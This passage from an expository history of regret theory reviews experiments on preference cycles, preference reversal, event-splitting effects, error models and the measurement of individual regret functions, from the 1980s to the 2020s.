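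In one of their examples, a safe option pays 1, and a risky option pays 2 or 0. Let the chance of 0 be 0.4, and let φ(d) = d, so regret is linear. Suppose the chooser always learns what the risky option paid. The safe option is then worth 1 − 0.6θ, because she misses out on an extra 1 with probability 0.6. The risky option is worth 1.2 − 0.4θ, which is higher for every θ. This agrees with the earlier result that linear regret does not affect choice.

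Now suppose that she learns what the risky option paid only if she chooses it. After taking the safe option, she knows only that the risky one would have paid 1.2 on average, so the safe option is worth 1 − 0.2θ. She prefers the safe option if θ is above 1. Only what she learns has changed, since the payoffs, probabilities and joint distribution are the same as before. A full description of the outcome therefore sometimes has to include her beliefs about the payoff she missed, as well as the pair of payoffs.

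With beliefs included, regret can produce the Allais choices from a single ticket. The values below come from putting the earlier utilities, c(0) = 0, c(1) = 10 and c(5) = 12, in place of money in the formula, with regret equal to the square of the shortfall. If she sees the ticket, P₁ is worth 9.6 and P₂ 9.1, while P₃ is worth 0.7 and P₄ 0.2. She takes P₁ and P₃, as the sure-thing principle requires. If she learns only her own payoff, P₁ is worth 9.99 and P₂ 9.1, so she still takes the sure million. But P₃ is worth about 1.01 and P₄ 1.19, so she takes P₄. She has little to regret when P₄ pays nothing, because P₃ would have paid a million on only one of those 90 tickets. Baccelli and Mongin's dilemma still holds, since this kind of regret reproduces the Allais choices by violating the sure-thing principle over money. The test of linearity above must also assume that people see what both options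 paid.

Battigalli and colleagues find a second complication in the idea of what the other option "would have paid". Someone who did not buy a share can look up its price to see what she would have earned, because the market would have moved the same way if she had bought it. Someone who stayed at home and tossed a coin instead of betting at a casino cannot know how the casino's bet would have gone, and her own toss gives no information about it. Even with linear regret, the two situations can lead to different choices. A state table does not show this difference, because each state in it fixes what both options pay.

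What people learn also provides a way to find out whether regret is behind a cycle. The table applies the same formula, again with choiceless utility and squared shortfalls, to D, P and S:

| Menu | If she learns what both options paid | If she learns only her own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| P and D | P (0.51 against 0.03) | P (1.02 against 0.53) |
| S and P | S (0.71 against 0.62) | S (1.00 against 0.62) |
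| D and S | D (0.20 against −0.20) | S (1.00 against 0.20) |

She cycles when she learns both payoffs, but when she learns only her own, she ranks S first, P second and D last. She no longer takes D over S, because if she chooses S she never finds out that D would have paid 18. If a person with these utilities still cycled when the forgone payoffs stayed hidden, this kind of regret could not be the reason, and enriched outcomes based on it would misdescribe her preferences.

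## The first experiments and the event-splitting effect, 1987 to 1998

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, and separately Harold Lindman, found that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down. This pattern, called preference reversal, was regret theory's first candidate for a real preference cycle. Wakker illustrated the pattern with two bets at the 2015 session where Sugden recounted the theory's history. The P-bet pays $4 with probability 0.97, and the $-bet pays $16 with probability 0.31. Most people choose the P-bet, yet most also say the $-bet is worth more money to them. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, is much rarer.

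Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $6. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, she prefers the $-bet to a sure $5 and a sure $5 to the P-bet. Since she also prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, her preferences form a cycle. Loomes and Sugden pointed out in 1983 that regret theory allows this cycle and rules out the opposite one. In the earlier example, D corresponds to the $-bet, P to the P-bet and S to the sure sum. The regret-averse person in that example chooses P over D, but she would be indifferent between P and a sure payment of about 3.90, and between D and one of about 4.60.

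Preference reversal was known before regret theory, so Starmer (2000) counts it as only weak support for the theory's more unusual predictions. Sugden recalls that when Lichtenstein visited Newcastle in August 1983, she thought he and Loomes were armchair economists playing with psychological ideas, and that they would have seen their mistake if they had run experiments. Loomes and Sugden applied to their university for £420, received half, got the rest from their department, and ran a pilot in May 1984.

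### Cycles in choices alone

Lichtenstein and Slovic believed that people think differently when they set a price than when they choose. If so, a reversal does not reveal a cycle, because the two tasks do not measure the same preference. The usual method of getting people to state honest prices was a second problem. The subject owns a bet and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives that amount. Otherwise, she plays the bet.

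Someone who maximises expected utility does best to name the price the bet is worth to her. If she names a higher price, she could miss an offer she prefers to the bet, and if she names a lower one, she could have to accept an offer she likes less. But Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that this method can fail if preferences violate independence. Each price she could name gives her a different lottery over the possible offers and the bet. Without independence, her ranking of these lotteries need not match her ranking of the bet against each offer. Uzi Segal reached a similar conclusion in 1988 with a different argument. Charles Holt had already objected in 1986 to paying for one randomly selected task, since a subject might treat the whole experiment as one large lottery. All three papers showed how a person with transitive preferences could produce reversals.

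Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Preference Reversal*, removed the prices and found the same pattern when subjects faced only choices. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991), they designed a larger experiment to meet all these objections. Two groups of 100 subjects answered 20 questions each. Fifteen of the questions covered every pair of options in five sets of three. Subjects could look through all the questions first and revise their answers at the end. Each subject held a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. A roll of a twenty-sided die selected the question that counted, and the ticket number determined the payment.

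The table lists the options, with payoffs in pounds, and the number of subjects out of 100 who cycled in each direction. A losing ticket paid nothing unless the table gives another payoff. In the predicted cycle, a subject prefers the second option to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

| Set | First option | Second option | Third option | Predicted cycle | Opposite cycle |
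|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 (0.30) | 8 (0.60) | 4 for certain | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 (0.15) | 8 (0.30) | 4 (0.50) | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 (0.40), otherwise 3 | 7.50 (0.70), otherwise 1 | 5 for certain | 28 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 (0.30) | 7 (0.55) | 6 (0.70) | 23 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 (0.18) | 7 (0.33) | 6 (0.42) | 19 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 (0.40) | 9 (0.60) | 4 for certain | 15 | 2 |
| 7 | 16 (0.20) | 9 (0.30) | 4 (0.50) | 13 | 9 |
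| 8 | 12 (0.30), otherwise 2.50 | 7 (0.70), otherwise 1.50 | 4.50 for certain | 20 | 1 |
| 9 | 15 (0.30) | 7.50 (0.45) | 7 (0.55) | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 (0.18) | 7.50 (0.27) | 7 (0.33) | 13 | 11 |

The predicted cycle was more common in all ten sets, and the difference was significant in seven. Across the sets, 98 subjects cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both and 72 not at all. If the two directions were equally likely, the probability of an imbalance this large would be less than one in ten trillion.

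Holt's objection cannot explain the imbalance. In either cycle, a subject chooses each of the three options once. A subject who treated the experiment as one large lottery would therefore get the same lottery from both cycles and have no reason to favour one. Loomes and colleagues also expected random mistakes to produce both cycles equally often, an assumption that critics later disputed.

The sizes of the imbalances also fit the theory. A state contributes to the predicted cycle only if the three options pay three different amounts in it. In sets 3 and 8, which have three such states, the predicted cycles outnumbered the opposite ones by an average of 23. The average difference was 14 in the six sets with two such states, and the difference was 2 in each of sets 9 and 10, which have only one. This comparison is rough because a state's contribution also depends on its probability and payoffs,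 which varied between the sets.

Even so, only 169 of the 1,000 sets of answers showed the predicted cycle, and about 80 percent were transitive. The cycle's direction also differs from that in Tversky's 1969 experiment. If his gambles are laid out so that any ticket that wins in the gamble with the smaller chance of winning also wins in the one with the larger chance, a regret-averse person could cycle only in the opposite direction to his students. Regret theory therefore cannot explain both experiments with the same assumption about ψ.

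### How much of preference reversal is a cycle

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, measured how much of preference reversal came from cycles and how much from pricing. Subjects priced both bets, chose between them, and chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They then examined the usual reversals in which this sum lay between the two prices. A subject whose prices matched her choices would prefer the $-bet to the sum and the sum to the P-bet, completing a cycle. Any other answers showed that at least one price was inconsistent with her choices.

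| Choices involving the fixed sum | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet over the sum, sum over the P-bet | Preference cycle | 10.0% |
| Sum over both bets | $-bet priced too high | 65.5% |
| Both bets over the sum | P-bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| P-bet over the sum, sum over the $-bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

Overpricing of the $-bet was therefore the main cause. Tversky and colleagues suggested that because a price is an amount of money, people setting one give too much weight to the amount they could win. Loomes and colleagues noted that the bets in this experiment had the structure for which regret theory predicts a cycle in the usual direction, so unsuitable bets cannot explain the small share of cycles.

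However, the 10 percent is a share of reversals, whereas Loomes and colleagues reported cycles as a share of all subjects. In the experiment by Tversky and colleagues, reversals made up between 40 and 50 percent of responses. If the reversals they could diagnose were typical, cycles made up 4 or 5 percent of all responses, compared with 17 percent for the predicted cycle in the 1991 experiment. The two results are compatible if some people do cycle but most reversals have another cause. In *Testing explanations of preference reversal* (2004), Cubitt, Munro and Starmer reported a later experiment, which found a pattern of reversals that none of the best-known economic explanations could account for.

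### Changing only the joint distribution

Cycles were one way to test regret theory. The other was to keep two lotteries the same and change which of their payoffs occur together. Loomes and Sugden published an experiment of this kind in 1987, in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice Under Uncertainty*, and Loomes published another in 1988. Han Bleichrodt, who also spoke at the 2015 session, used the second to explain the method. Subjects considered two options, one of which paid £12 with probability 0.6. The other paid a larger prize with probability 0.4, and the question was how large this prize had to be to make the options equally attractive. In the first table, the options never win together:

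| Option | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier | a₀ | 0 |
| Safer | 0 | 12 |

In the second, the safer option wins whenever the riskier one does:

| Option | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | a₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Safer | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Any theory that assigns each lottery its own value requires a₀ and a₁ to be equal. In regret theory, indifference in the first table means 0.4ψ(a₀, 0) = 0.6ψ(12, 0), so ψ(a₀, 0) is one and a half times ψ(12, 0). Regret aversion makes ψ(a₀, 0) greater than ψ(a₀, 12) + ψ(12, 0), so ψ(a₀, 12) is less than half of ψ(12, 0). But indifference in the second table requires 0.4ψ(a₁, 12) = 0.2ψ(12, 0), so ψ(a₁, 12) is exactly half of ψ(12, 0), and a₁ must therefore be larger than a₀. Loomes found values of £17.52 for a₀ and £22.58 for a₁, an increase of 29 percent.

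This evidence looked strong. Bleichrodt listed eight studies from 1987 to 1992 that supported regret theory, all written or co-written by Loomes, Sugden or Starmer. Starmer and Sugden later found the flaw in the method.

### One payoff in two columns

Besides changing the joint distribution, Loomes's second table shows the safer option's £12 in two columns instead of one. People may give a payoff more weight when they see it twice, even if its total probability stays the same. This is called the event-splitting effect. It would make the safer option more attractive in the second table, so people would need a larger a₁ to match it, as regret theory also predicts.

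In the 1979 version of prospect theory, this cannot happen if people first apply what Starmer calls the rule of combination, which adds the probabilities of identical payoffs. If they skip this step, they apply the weighting function w to each column separately. A payoff with probability 0.55 then has the weight w(0.55) when it occupies one column, but w(0.45) + w(0.10) when it occupies two. The second weight is larger if w is subadditive over these probabilities.

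Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, tested for the two effects independently. ("Juxtaposition" is their word for the way two options' payoffs line up across states.) One of their pairs offered £11 with probability 0.45 against £7 with probability 0.55. These probabilities make it possible to separate the two effects with three displays:

| Display | Option | Tickets 1–45 | Tickets 46–55 | Tickets 56–100 |
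|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, £7 split | Riskier | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| | Safer | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Overlap, £7 split | Riskier | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| | Safer | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The remaining display, which has no overlap and no split, is the same as the first one in the table except that a single column covers tickets 46 to 100. Splitting that column in two changes how many times £7 appears in the display, but not the joint distribution. The two displays in the table differ only in their joint distribution. In both, the safer option shows £7 in one column of 45 tickets and one of 10, and the riskier option's payoffs also keep the same column sizes. Earlier experiments had compared the display with no split or overlap to the display with both, so they had changed two things at once.

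A numerical example shows why the middle step matters. Take the regret-averse person from before, with Q(d) = d + d², and let c(7) = 1.55 and c(11) = 2.1. When the options do not overlap, the regret value of the riskier one is

0.45Q(2.1) − 0.55Q(1.55) ≈ 0.76,

whether or not the £7 is split. When they overlap, it is

0.45Q(0.55) − 0.10Q(1.55) ≈ −0.01,

so she narrowly prefers the safer option.

Now take someone who feels no regret but weights each column separately, with the same utilities and w(0.10) = 0.17, w(0.45) = 0.43 and w(0.55) = 0.50. The riskier option is always worth 0.43 × 2.1 ≈ 0.90 to her. The safer option is worth 0.50 × 1.55 ≈ 0.78 in one column and 0.60 × 1.55 = 0.93 in two. The two people therefore make these choices:

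| Display | Regret aversion | Separate weights for each column |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, £7 in one column | Riskier | Riskier |
| No overlap, £7 in two columns | Riskier | Safer |
| Overlap, £7 in two columns | Safer | Safer |

They agree in the first and last rows, which correspond to the earlier experiments. Only the middle row can tell them apart.

Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting largely accounted for the apparent correlation effects in earlier experiments. Their conclusion allowed for some sensitivity to the joint distribution, but far less than the original comparisons had suggested. In *Event-splitting effects or regret-aversion* (1995), Steven Humphrey tested the two explanations again, and his results supported the same conclusion.

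More recent evidence confirms that splitting can have a large effect by itself. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, gave 400 people choices online, shown in state tables, and paid them according to their answers. Splitting the column that favoured the safer option increased the share who chose it by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added another 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event splitting*, found that the effect has also complicated tests of salience theory, a later theory of correlation-sensitive choice.

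Guhling and Römeis also found that moving part of the split column to the far right of the table reduced the effect by roughly 9 points. Column position may therefore be a problem even in the controlled comparison. In the displays above, the £7 columns are on the right when the options do not overlap and on the left when they do. If people pay more attention to the left of a table, this change favours the safer option, and the result looks like regret aversion. Experimenters also have to vary the column order before they can attribute a remaining difference to the joint distribution.

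### Whether splitting also explains the cycles

The same problem affects the 1991 experiment. When subjects compared P with D, the table showed P's £8 in two columns, because D won on only half of the tickets that won with P. When they compared P with S, the £8 appeared in only one column. Event-splitting therefore made P more attractive against D than against S, which is what the predicted cycle requires.

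It can even produce the whole cycle without any regret. Let the utilities be 1 for £4, 1.7 for £8 and 3 for £18, as before, with w(0.3) = 0.35 and w(0.6) = 0.53, and let a sure payoff have a weight of 1:

- Against D, P is worth (0.35 + 0.35) × 1.7 = 1.19. D is worth 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, so she chooses P.
- Against S, P is worth only 0.53 × 1.7 ≈ 0.90. S is worth 1, so she chooses S.
- D is still worth 1.05 against S, so she chooses D.

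Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, states that such a cycle requires w(0.3) + w(0.3) to exceed w(0.6). This condition is not sufficient, because the utilities must also fall in the right range.

Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, ran four experiments to find the cause of the cycles. According to Humphrey, they compared the original tables with controlled tables, which showed each payoff in the same number of columns in every choice where it appeared. For the £18, £8 and £4 options, with the original tables, 12.2 percent of subjects made the predicted cycle and 2.2 percent made the opposite one. With the controlled tables, the figures were 11.1 and 3.3 percent. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting was not the cause.

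They also tried a third format, which described each option in a separate strip, without columns running through both. David Harless had reported in 1992 that evidence of regret disappeared with strips. When they used strips for the same options, the rate of predicted cycles fell to around 9 percent. In sets where every payoff was positive, the rate was around 19.5 percent with tables and 9 percent with strips. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* reports that tables increased both the number of cycles and the imbalance between the two directions.

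This fits the idea behind regret theory, since a table makes it easier to compare payoffs state by state. But if ψ described a stable preference, it should not matter whether the same payoffs on the same tickets appear in a table or in two strips. The theory also needs to explain when people compare options state by state. This limits what it can explain outside the laboratory, where few choices come with a state table.

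Humphrey doubted that the comparison of tables had ruled out event-splitting. Different people had answered the original and controlled questions, and the two groups seemed to differ in their attitudes to risk. For example, the choice between D and P was identical in both formats, but significantly fewer people in the controlled group chose P. More people in that group also chose S over D (61 out of 90, compared with 49 out of 90). If the groups had been alike, removing the effect of splitting might have reduced the number of cycles.

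His own experiment avoided this problem by asking the same 80 people every question. They answered 60 questions in random order on a computer, which showed all options as strips. Humphrey used three sets of payoffs and varied whether the middle option's winning payoff appeared in one part or two. Adding up his results gives the following totals out of 240 for each format:

| Parts in which the middle option's payoff appeared | Predicted cycle | Opposite cycle |
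|---|---|---|
| Two in the first choice, one in the second | 39 (16%) | 4 (2%) |
| Two in both choices | 27 (11%) | 0 |
| One in both choices | 24 (10%) | 3 (1%) |

The first row reproduces the uneven splitting of the 1991 tables, and the others remove it. When it was removed, predicted cycles became less common but still greatly outnumbered the opposite ones. The difference was significant for only one pair of formats in one set of payoffs. Humphrey also tested for event-splitting in individual choices and found it in just 2 of 21 tests, which surprised him because the effect had appeared so reliably elsewhere. One possible reason is that he never split the zero payoffs. If people dislike seeing "0" twice, that dislike may explain part of the effect in earlier studies.

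His experiment also weakened some other explanations of the cycles. They appeared even in a set without a sure payment, which was evidence against the idea that they depended on the attraction of one. Raising the payoffs by 75 percent left the number of predicted cycles at 31 out of 240. The cycles also persisted when subjects answered some of the questions a second time.

The regret explanation remains in doubt even though the cycles survived, because the theory ties them to the correlation effect. Both depend on the surplus ψ(h, l) − ψ(h, m) − ψ(m, l) that regret aversion creates. For the £11 and £7 options, where h is 11, m is 7 and l is 0, overlap changes the regret value by 0.45 times this surplus. A surplus large enough to produce cycles should also produce clear shifts in choice when the joint distribution of similar payoffs changes. Yet event-splitting accounted for most of those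 shifts but not for most of the cycles. Regret theory can accommodate this if ψ departs from a difference in utilities for some payoffs and hardly at all for others, but it gives no reason to expect that pattern.

Humphrey was unsure that anticipated regret was responsible. In many of his questions, subjects would never learn what the rejected option would have paid, so they had little reason to anticipate regret. He thought they might be using a rule of thumb that led them to compare payoffs across options, and that regret theory might describe the resulting choices without identifying their cause.

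## Random error and the measurement of individual regret functions, 1993 to 2023

The cycles that remained after experimenters controlled for event-splitting could still have resulted from mistakes. Loomes and colleagues had expected mistakes to produce cycles in both directions equally often, but mistakes can favour one direction.

### How mistakes produce cycles

Suppose someone ranks S first, P second and D last, and has a 10 percent chance in each choice of picking the option she likes less. She shows the predicted cycle (P over D, S over P, D over S) if she errs only between D and S, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. She shows the opposite cycle if she errs in the other two choices and chooses correctly between D and S, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The predicted cycle is therefore nine times as likely as the opposite one, even though her preferences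 are transitive.

For someone with the reverse ranking, the two probabilities are swapped. A population split evenly between these two rankings would therefore show both cycles equally often, and the imbalance appears when one ranking is more common. Unequal error rates can increase this imbalance. If people who rank S first and D last err in 30 percent of their choices between D and S, but in only 5 percent of their other choices, 27 percent of them show the predicted cycle and 0.2 percent show the opposite one.

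In *Intransitive cycles*, Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) built a statistical model on this idea. Three choices between pairs can produce eight patterns of answers, six transitive and two cyclic. The model assumes that each person has one of these as her true pattern, and that each choice has its own error rate. Sopher and Gigliotti estimated the error rates and the share of people with each true pattern. A version with only the six transitive patterns explained their first experiment as well as the full version did. From this and a second experiment, they concluded that the cycles were random errors.

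Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, used set 4 of the 1991 experiment to show that a model's good fit is weak evidence for it. If all three choices have the same error rate, the best-fitting model has no errors, and the 23 percent of subjects who made the predicted cycle truly had cyclic preferences. If the error rates can differ, a model with no cyclic preferences fits almost perfectly, with error rates of 1, 9 and 31 percent. One round of three choices gives only seven independent frequencies, too few to estimate the ten unknowns in the full model or the eight in the transitive version.

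The 31 percent is hard to believe, however. In this fit, 79 percent of people rank the safest option first and the riskiest last, yet they make the most mistakes when choosing between these two. Many models of error assume that people err more often when two options are close in value, which implies that they should make the fewest mistakes when choosing between their best and worst options.

### Asking each question twice

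Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking each question twice. If a choice has error rate e, a person gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she prefers. The share of people who switch can therefore be used to calculate e without any assumption about transitivity. In Birnbaum and Schmidt's first experiment, 73 of 313 people switched in one of the choices, which implies an error rate of 13.5 percent.

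Repeating the choices also distinguishes true cycles from accidental ones. The person in the example above, who errs 10 percent of the time, has a less than 1 percent chance of making the predicted cycle twice in a row. Someone with the same error rate whose true preferences form the cycle has a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶).

Birnbaum and Schmidt gave 314 psychology students in California the options from set 3, which had produced the most predicted cycles in 1991, with payoffs in dollars. They gave 103 students in Hannover the same options plus D, P and S. Every option filled three columns in every choice, so event-splitting could not affect the results. Each choice appeared twice, with the positions of the two options swapped.

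| Group and options | Predicted cycle, each version | Predicted cycle, both versions | Opposite cycle, both versions | Estimated share with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, set 3 | 25 and 22 of 313 | 2 | 4 | 3% |
| Hannover, set 3 | 6 and 6 of 103 | 3 | 2 | 7% |
| Hannover, D, P and S | 3 and 3 of 103 | 2 | 0 | 2% |

The 3 percent does not differ significantly from zero, but the other two estimates do. Neither group showed the earlier imbalance between the two directions. Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that the burden of proof should now fall on anyone who thinks intransitive models describe more than 5 or 10 percent of people. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, later asked 220 people every question four times and found a violation rate of about 3 percent.

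Event-splitting may explain why set 3 produced so many more cycles in 1991. Birnbaum and Schmidt took a transitive model that gives each column its own weight and applied it to the 1991 displays, using parameters from earlier data. The model reproduces the whole cycle, although one of the three preferences depends on a margin of only 0.01.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used a different model of variable choice in *Transitivity of preferences*. Birnbaum (2011) contrasts it with his own in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. He assumes that people have a fixed pattern of preferences and sometimes depart from it by mistake. In the other model, a person draws a ranking at random from a mixture of transitive rankings each time she makes a choice.

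Such a person can appear to cycle if one judges her preferences by the majority of her answers, as Tversky did. Suppose she draws the rankings S-P-D, P-D-S and D-S-P equally often. She then chooses S over P two thirds of the time, and likewise P over D and D over S, even though every answer comes from a transitive ranking. But a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so in this model the probabilities of the three choices cannot add up to more than 2.

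The limit for a loop of five choices is 4. For Tversky's student who usually chose each gamble over the next but chose e over a, the five proportions add up to 4.10. With 20 trials per pair, chance could easily produce an excess of 0.10. The same was generally true of the other studies that Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined.

This test can miss real cycles because it uses only the proportions of answers, not which answers a person gave together. Someone who follows the predicted cycle half the time and the opposite cycle the other half never has a transitive ranking. Yet she chooses each option in a pair half the time, so the three probabilities add up to only 1.5.

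### The trade-off method

All these experiments gave everyone the same options. A regret-averse person need not cycle among D, P and S, so the absence of cycles might only mean that most subjects would have needed different payoffs to cycle. A better test would first measure each person's c and Q and then use them to construct options that should make that person cycle.

It may seem impossible to measure the utilities of someone whose preferences are intransitive. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, did so with the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe had introduced in 1996 to measure utility when people do not treat probabilities linearly. In one of their two measurements, an event with probability one half decided the payoffs, in euros:

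1. Find the amount x₁ that makes the person indifferent between "x₁ if the event occurs, otherwise 13" and "20 if it occurs, otherwise 17". By the regret rule, ψ(x₁, 20) = ψ(17, 13).
2. Replace the 20 with x₁, and find the x₂ that makes her indifferent between "x₂, otherwise 13" and "x₁, otherwise 17". Now ψ(x₂, x₁) = ψ(17, 13).
3. Continue in the same way up to x₅.

Both advantages equal ψ(17, 13), and in the 1982 model equal advantages mean equal differences in c, so the amounts are equally spaced in utility. The average sequence was 20, 28.50, 36.60, 44.50, 52.90 and 61.30. Setting c(20) to 0 and c(x₅) to 1 puts neighbouring amounts 0.2 apart in utility. The procedure does not involve inferring a preference between two options from their comparisons with a third, so it does not require transitivity.

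The second stage measures Q. For a chosen probability p, find the amount z that makes the person indifferent between "x₄ with probability p, otherwise 20" and "x₃ with probability p, otherwise z". Then

pQ(0.2) = (1 − p)Q(c(z)).

If Q(0.2) is set to 1, Q(c(z)) equals p/(1 − p), which is 3 when p = 3/4. Under expected utility, c(z) would then be 0.6, three times 0.2. In the first of the two measurements, which used a probability of one third and slightly different payoffs in the first stage, the average c(z) was only 0.34. A utility difference 1.7 times as large as 0.2 therefore counted three times as much, as regret aversion predicts.

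Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 55 students in Barcelona and excluded one who did not understand the tasks. Each option paid one amount in each of two columns, so the results did not depend on event-splitting. Utility was close to linear. Power functions fitted to the average data gave Q an exponent of 1.89 in one measurement and 1.73 in the other, where 1 would mean expected utility. Judged by the area under each person's curve, Q was convex for 37 people and concave for 4 in the first measurement, and convex for 41 and concave for 5 in the second.

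The estimates for individuals were much less reliable. The correlation between a person's two exponents was 0.02, or 0.15 by rank, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The method could show that the group was regret averse, but a person's score in one measurement was almost useless for predicting her score in the other.

The second stage also cannot easily tell regret from probability weighting. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the better payoff gets the weight w(p) and the worse one 1 − w(p), so the same indifference implies

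w(p)/(1 − w(p)) = c(z)/0.2.

With c(z) = 0.34, w(3/4) is about 0.63. A person who feels no regret but underweights large probabilities and overweights small ones would therefore appear to have a convex Q.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by setting p = 1/2. Regret theory then requires z to equal x₁, while prospect theory requires this only if w(1/2) is exactly one half. The averages were close, at 30.7 and 32.2 in one measurement and 25.9 and 26.7 in the other. But the researchers had first excluded seven people from both measurements, and four more from the first, because their z and x₁ were too far apart, and these were the people whose answers most contradicted regret theory. With everyone included, the difference in the first measurement was significant by one test but not by another.

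Critics such as Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström raised another objection to the trade-off method. Because each answer becomes a payoff in the next question, a subject who overstates x₁ makes all the later options more attractive, and she may play one of them for money. The procedure made this hard to notice, because subjects never stated an amount but made a series of choices that narrowed down the point of indifference. Bleichrodt and colleagues also measured x₁ again at the end. Subjects could not have known about the chain when they first answered, so those who learned to exploit it should have given higher values the second time. In one measurement the mean rose from 34.6 to 37.3, but the difference was not significant and came from one outlier. In the other it fell from 28.5 to 28.3. Even if a subject whose true c and Q are linear overstated every step equally, the z she reports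 would grow in proportion to the steps, so her measured Q would still be linear, not convex.

### Choices made to measure

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, used these measurements to predict cycles person by person. Their 54 subjects were students in Rotterdam, each with a one in ten chance of playing one of their choices for money. After the two measurement stages, each student chose between the options in 14 sets of three, made up of amounts from her own sequence. This is one of the sets, with the average amounts in euros:

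| Option | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | x₄ = 75.60 | x₄ = 75.60 | x₂ = 45.50 |
| G | x₂ = 45.50 | x₅ = 90.40 | x₃ = 60.90 |
| H | x₃ = 60.90 | x₃ = 60.90 | x₄ = 75.60 |

Neighbouring amounts are one step of utility apart, so each option is worth ten steps in total, and a person who maximises expected utility is indifferent among all three. Compared with G, F is two steps better in state 1 and one step worse in each of the others. Its regret value is

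⅓[Q(0.4) − 2Q(0.2)],

which is positive for any strictly convex Q. G against H and H against F give the same expression. Even slight regret aversion should therefore produce the cycle F over G, G over H and H over F, while a concave Q should produce the opposite one.

Baillon and colleagues excluded four students whose repeated measurements differed greatly. Of the other 50, 35 had a convex Q and 15 a concave one, and the pooled exponent was 1.67. But the predicted cycle appeared in only 28 of 700 cases (4 percent), and the opposite cycle in 45. When the researchers repeated some of these choices, students gave the same answer 73 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16 percent by the formula above. At that rate, someone who truly had the predicted cycle would show it 59 percent of the time. If all 35 students with a convex Q had truly cyclic preferences, the cycle should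 have appeared in about 40 percent of cases.

If the students had chosen by tossing a coin, a quarter of the cases would have been cycles, but the two kinds of cycle together made up only a tenth. The students therefore had fairly consistent preferences among these options. This is also a problem for expected utility theory, which predicts indifference in nearly every set.

To check whether errors could have hidden the cycles, Baillon and colleagues simulated the experiment with 120,000 artificial subjects who followed regret theory but made mistakes at every stage. Cycles appeared in at least about a quarter of cases under every set of assumptions, and in about half under the more realistic ones. The simulated experiments also nearly always detected the link between a person's Q and her choices. In the real data, people with a more convex Q did not make more of the predicted choices. Among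 people whose Q departed significantly from a straight line, predicted cycles were more frequent with greater convexity and opposite cycles with greater concavity, but none of these people cycled in more than 3 of the 14 sets.

Six of the sets also tested Loomes's 2010 perceived relative argument model, in which people give less weight to differences between similar probabilities or payoffs. The model predicts the same cycles, and statistical tests rejected it as well.

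### Why the predicted cycles were missing

Baillon and colleagues suspect that states should not be evaluated separately, as they are in regret theory. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weight of a payoff depends on its rank within its option. Such weighting would explain both findings, since it makes Q look convex but does not cause cycles. They used the second-stage answers to estimate each person's weighting function, and the resulting prospect theory values helped to predict the third-stage choices. However, in some of the nine sets where prospect theory made a clear prediction, most students chose differently.

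Random measurement error seems unlikely to explain the missing cycles. A small error in the sequence could remove a predicted cycle, because with the pooled exponent of 1.67 and linear utility, the preference for F over G is worth only about €2.70, while the typical gap between two measurements of the same person's x₁ was €4.80. However, the simulation allowed for such errors and still produced many cycles. It also showed that random error tends to make Q look less convex than it is. In one realistic scenario, the true exponents averaged 2 but the estimates averaged only 1.35. This suggests that the students were more regret averse than they appeared, which makes the missing cycles harder to explain. A systematic bias, most obviously probability weighting, could still be responsible.

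It is also possible that people were regret averse during the measurements but not in the later choices. The measurements used options with two payoffs and the test used options with three, and Baillon and colleagues suggest that people may use simpler rules when a choice becomes more complex. The second stage also measured only advantages over the lowest amount, 20, while the cycle among F, G and H depends on advantages such as ψ(x₄, x₂). In the 1982 model, ψ(x₄, x₂) must equal ψ(x₂, 20) because both cover two steps, but in the more general 1987 form they can differ. A defender can therefore keep the general theory, but only by accepting that regret aversion measured at one level of payoffs does not predict choices at another.

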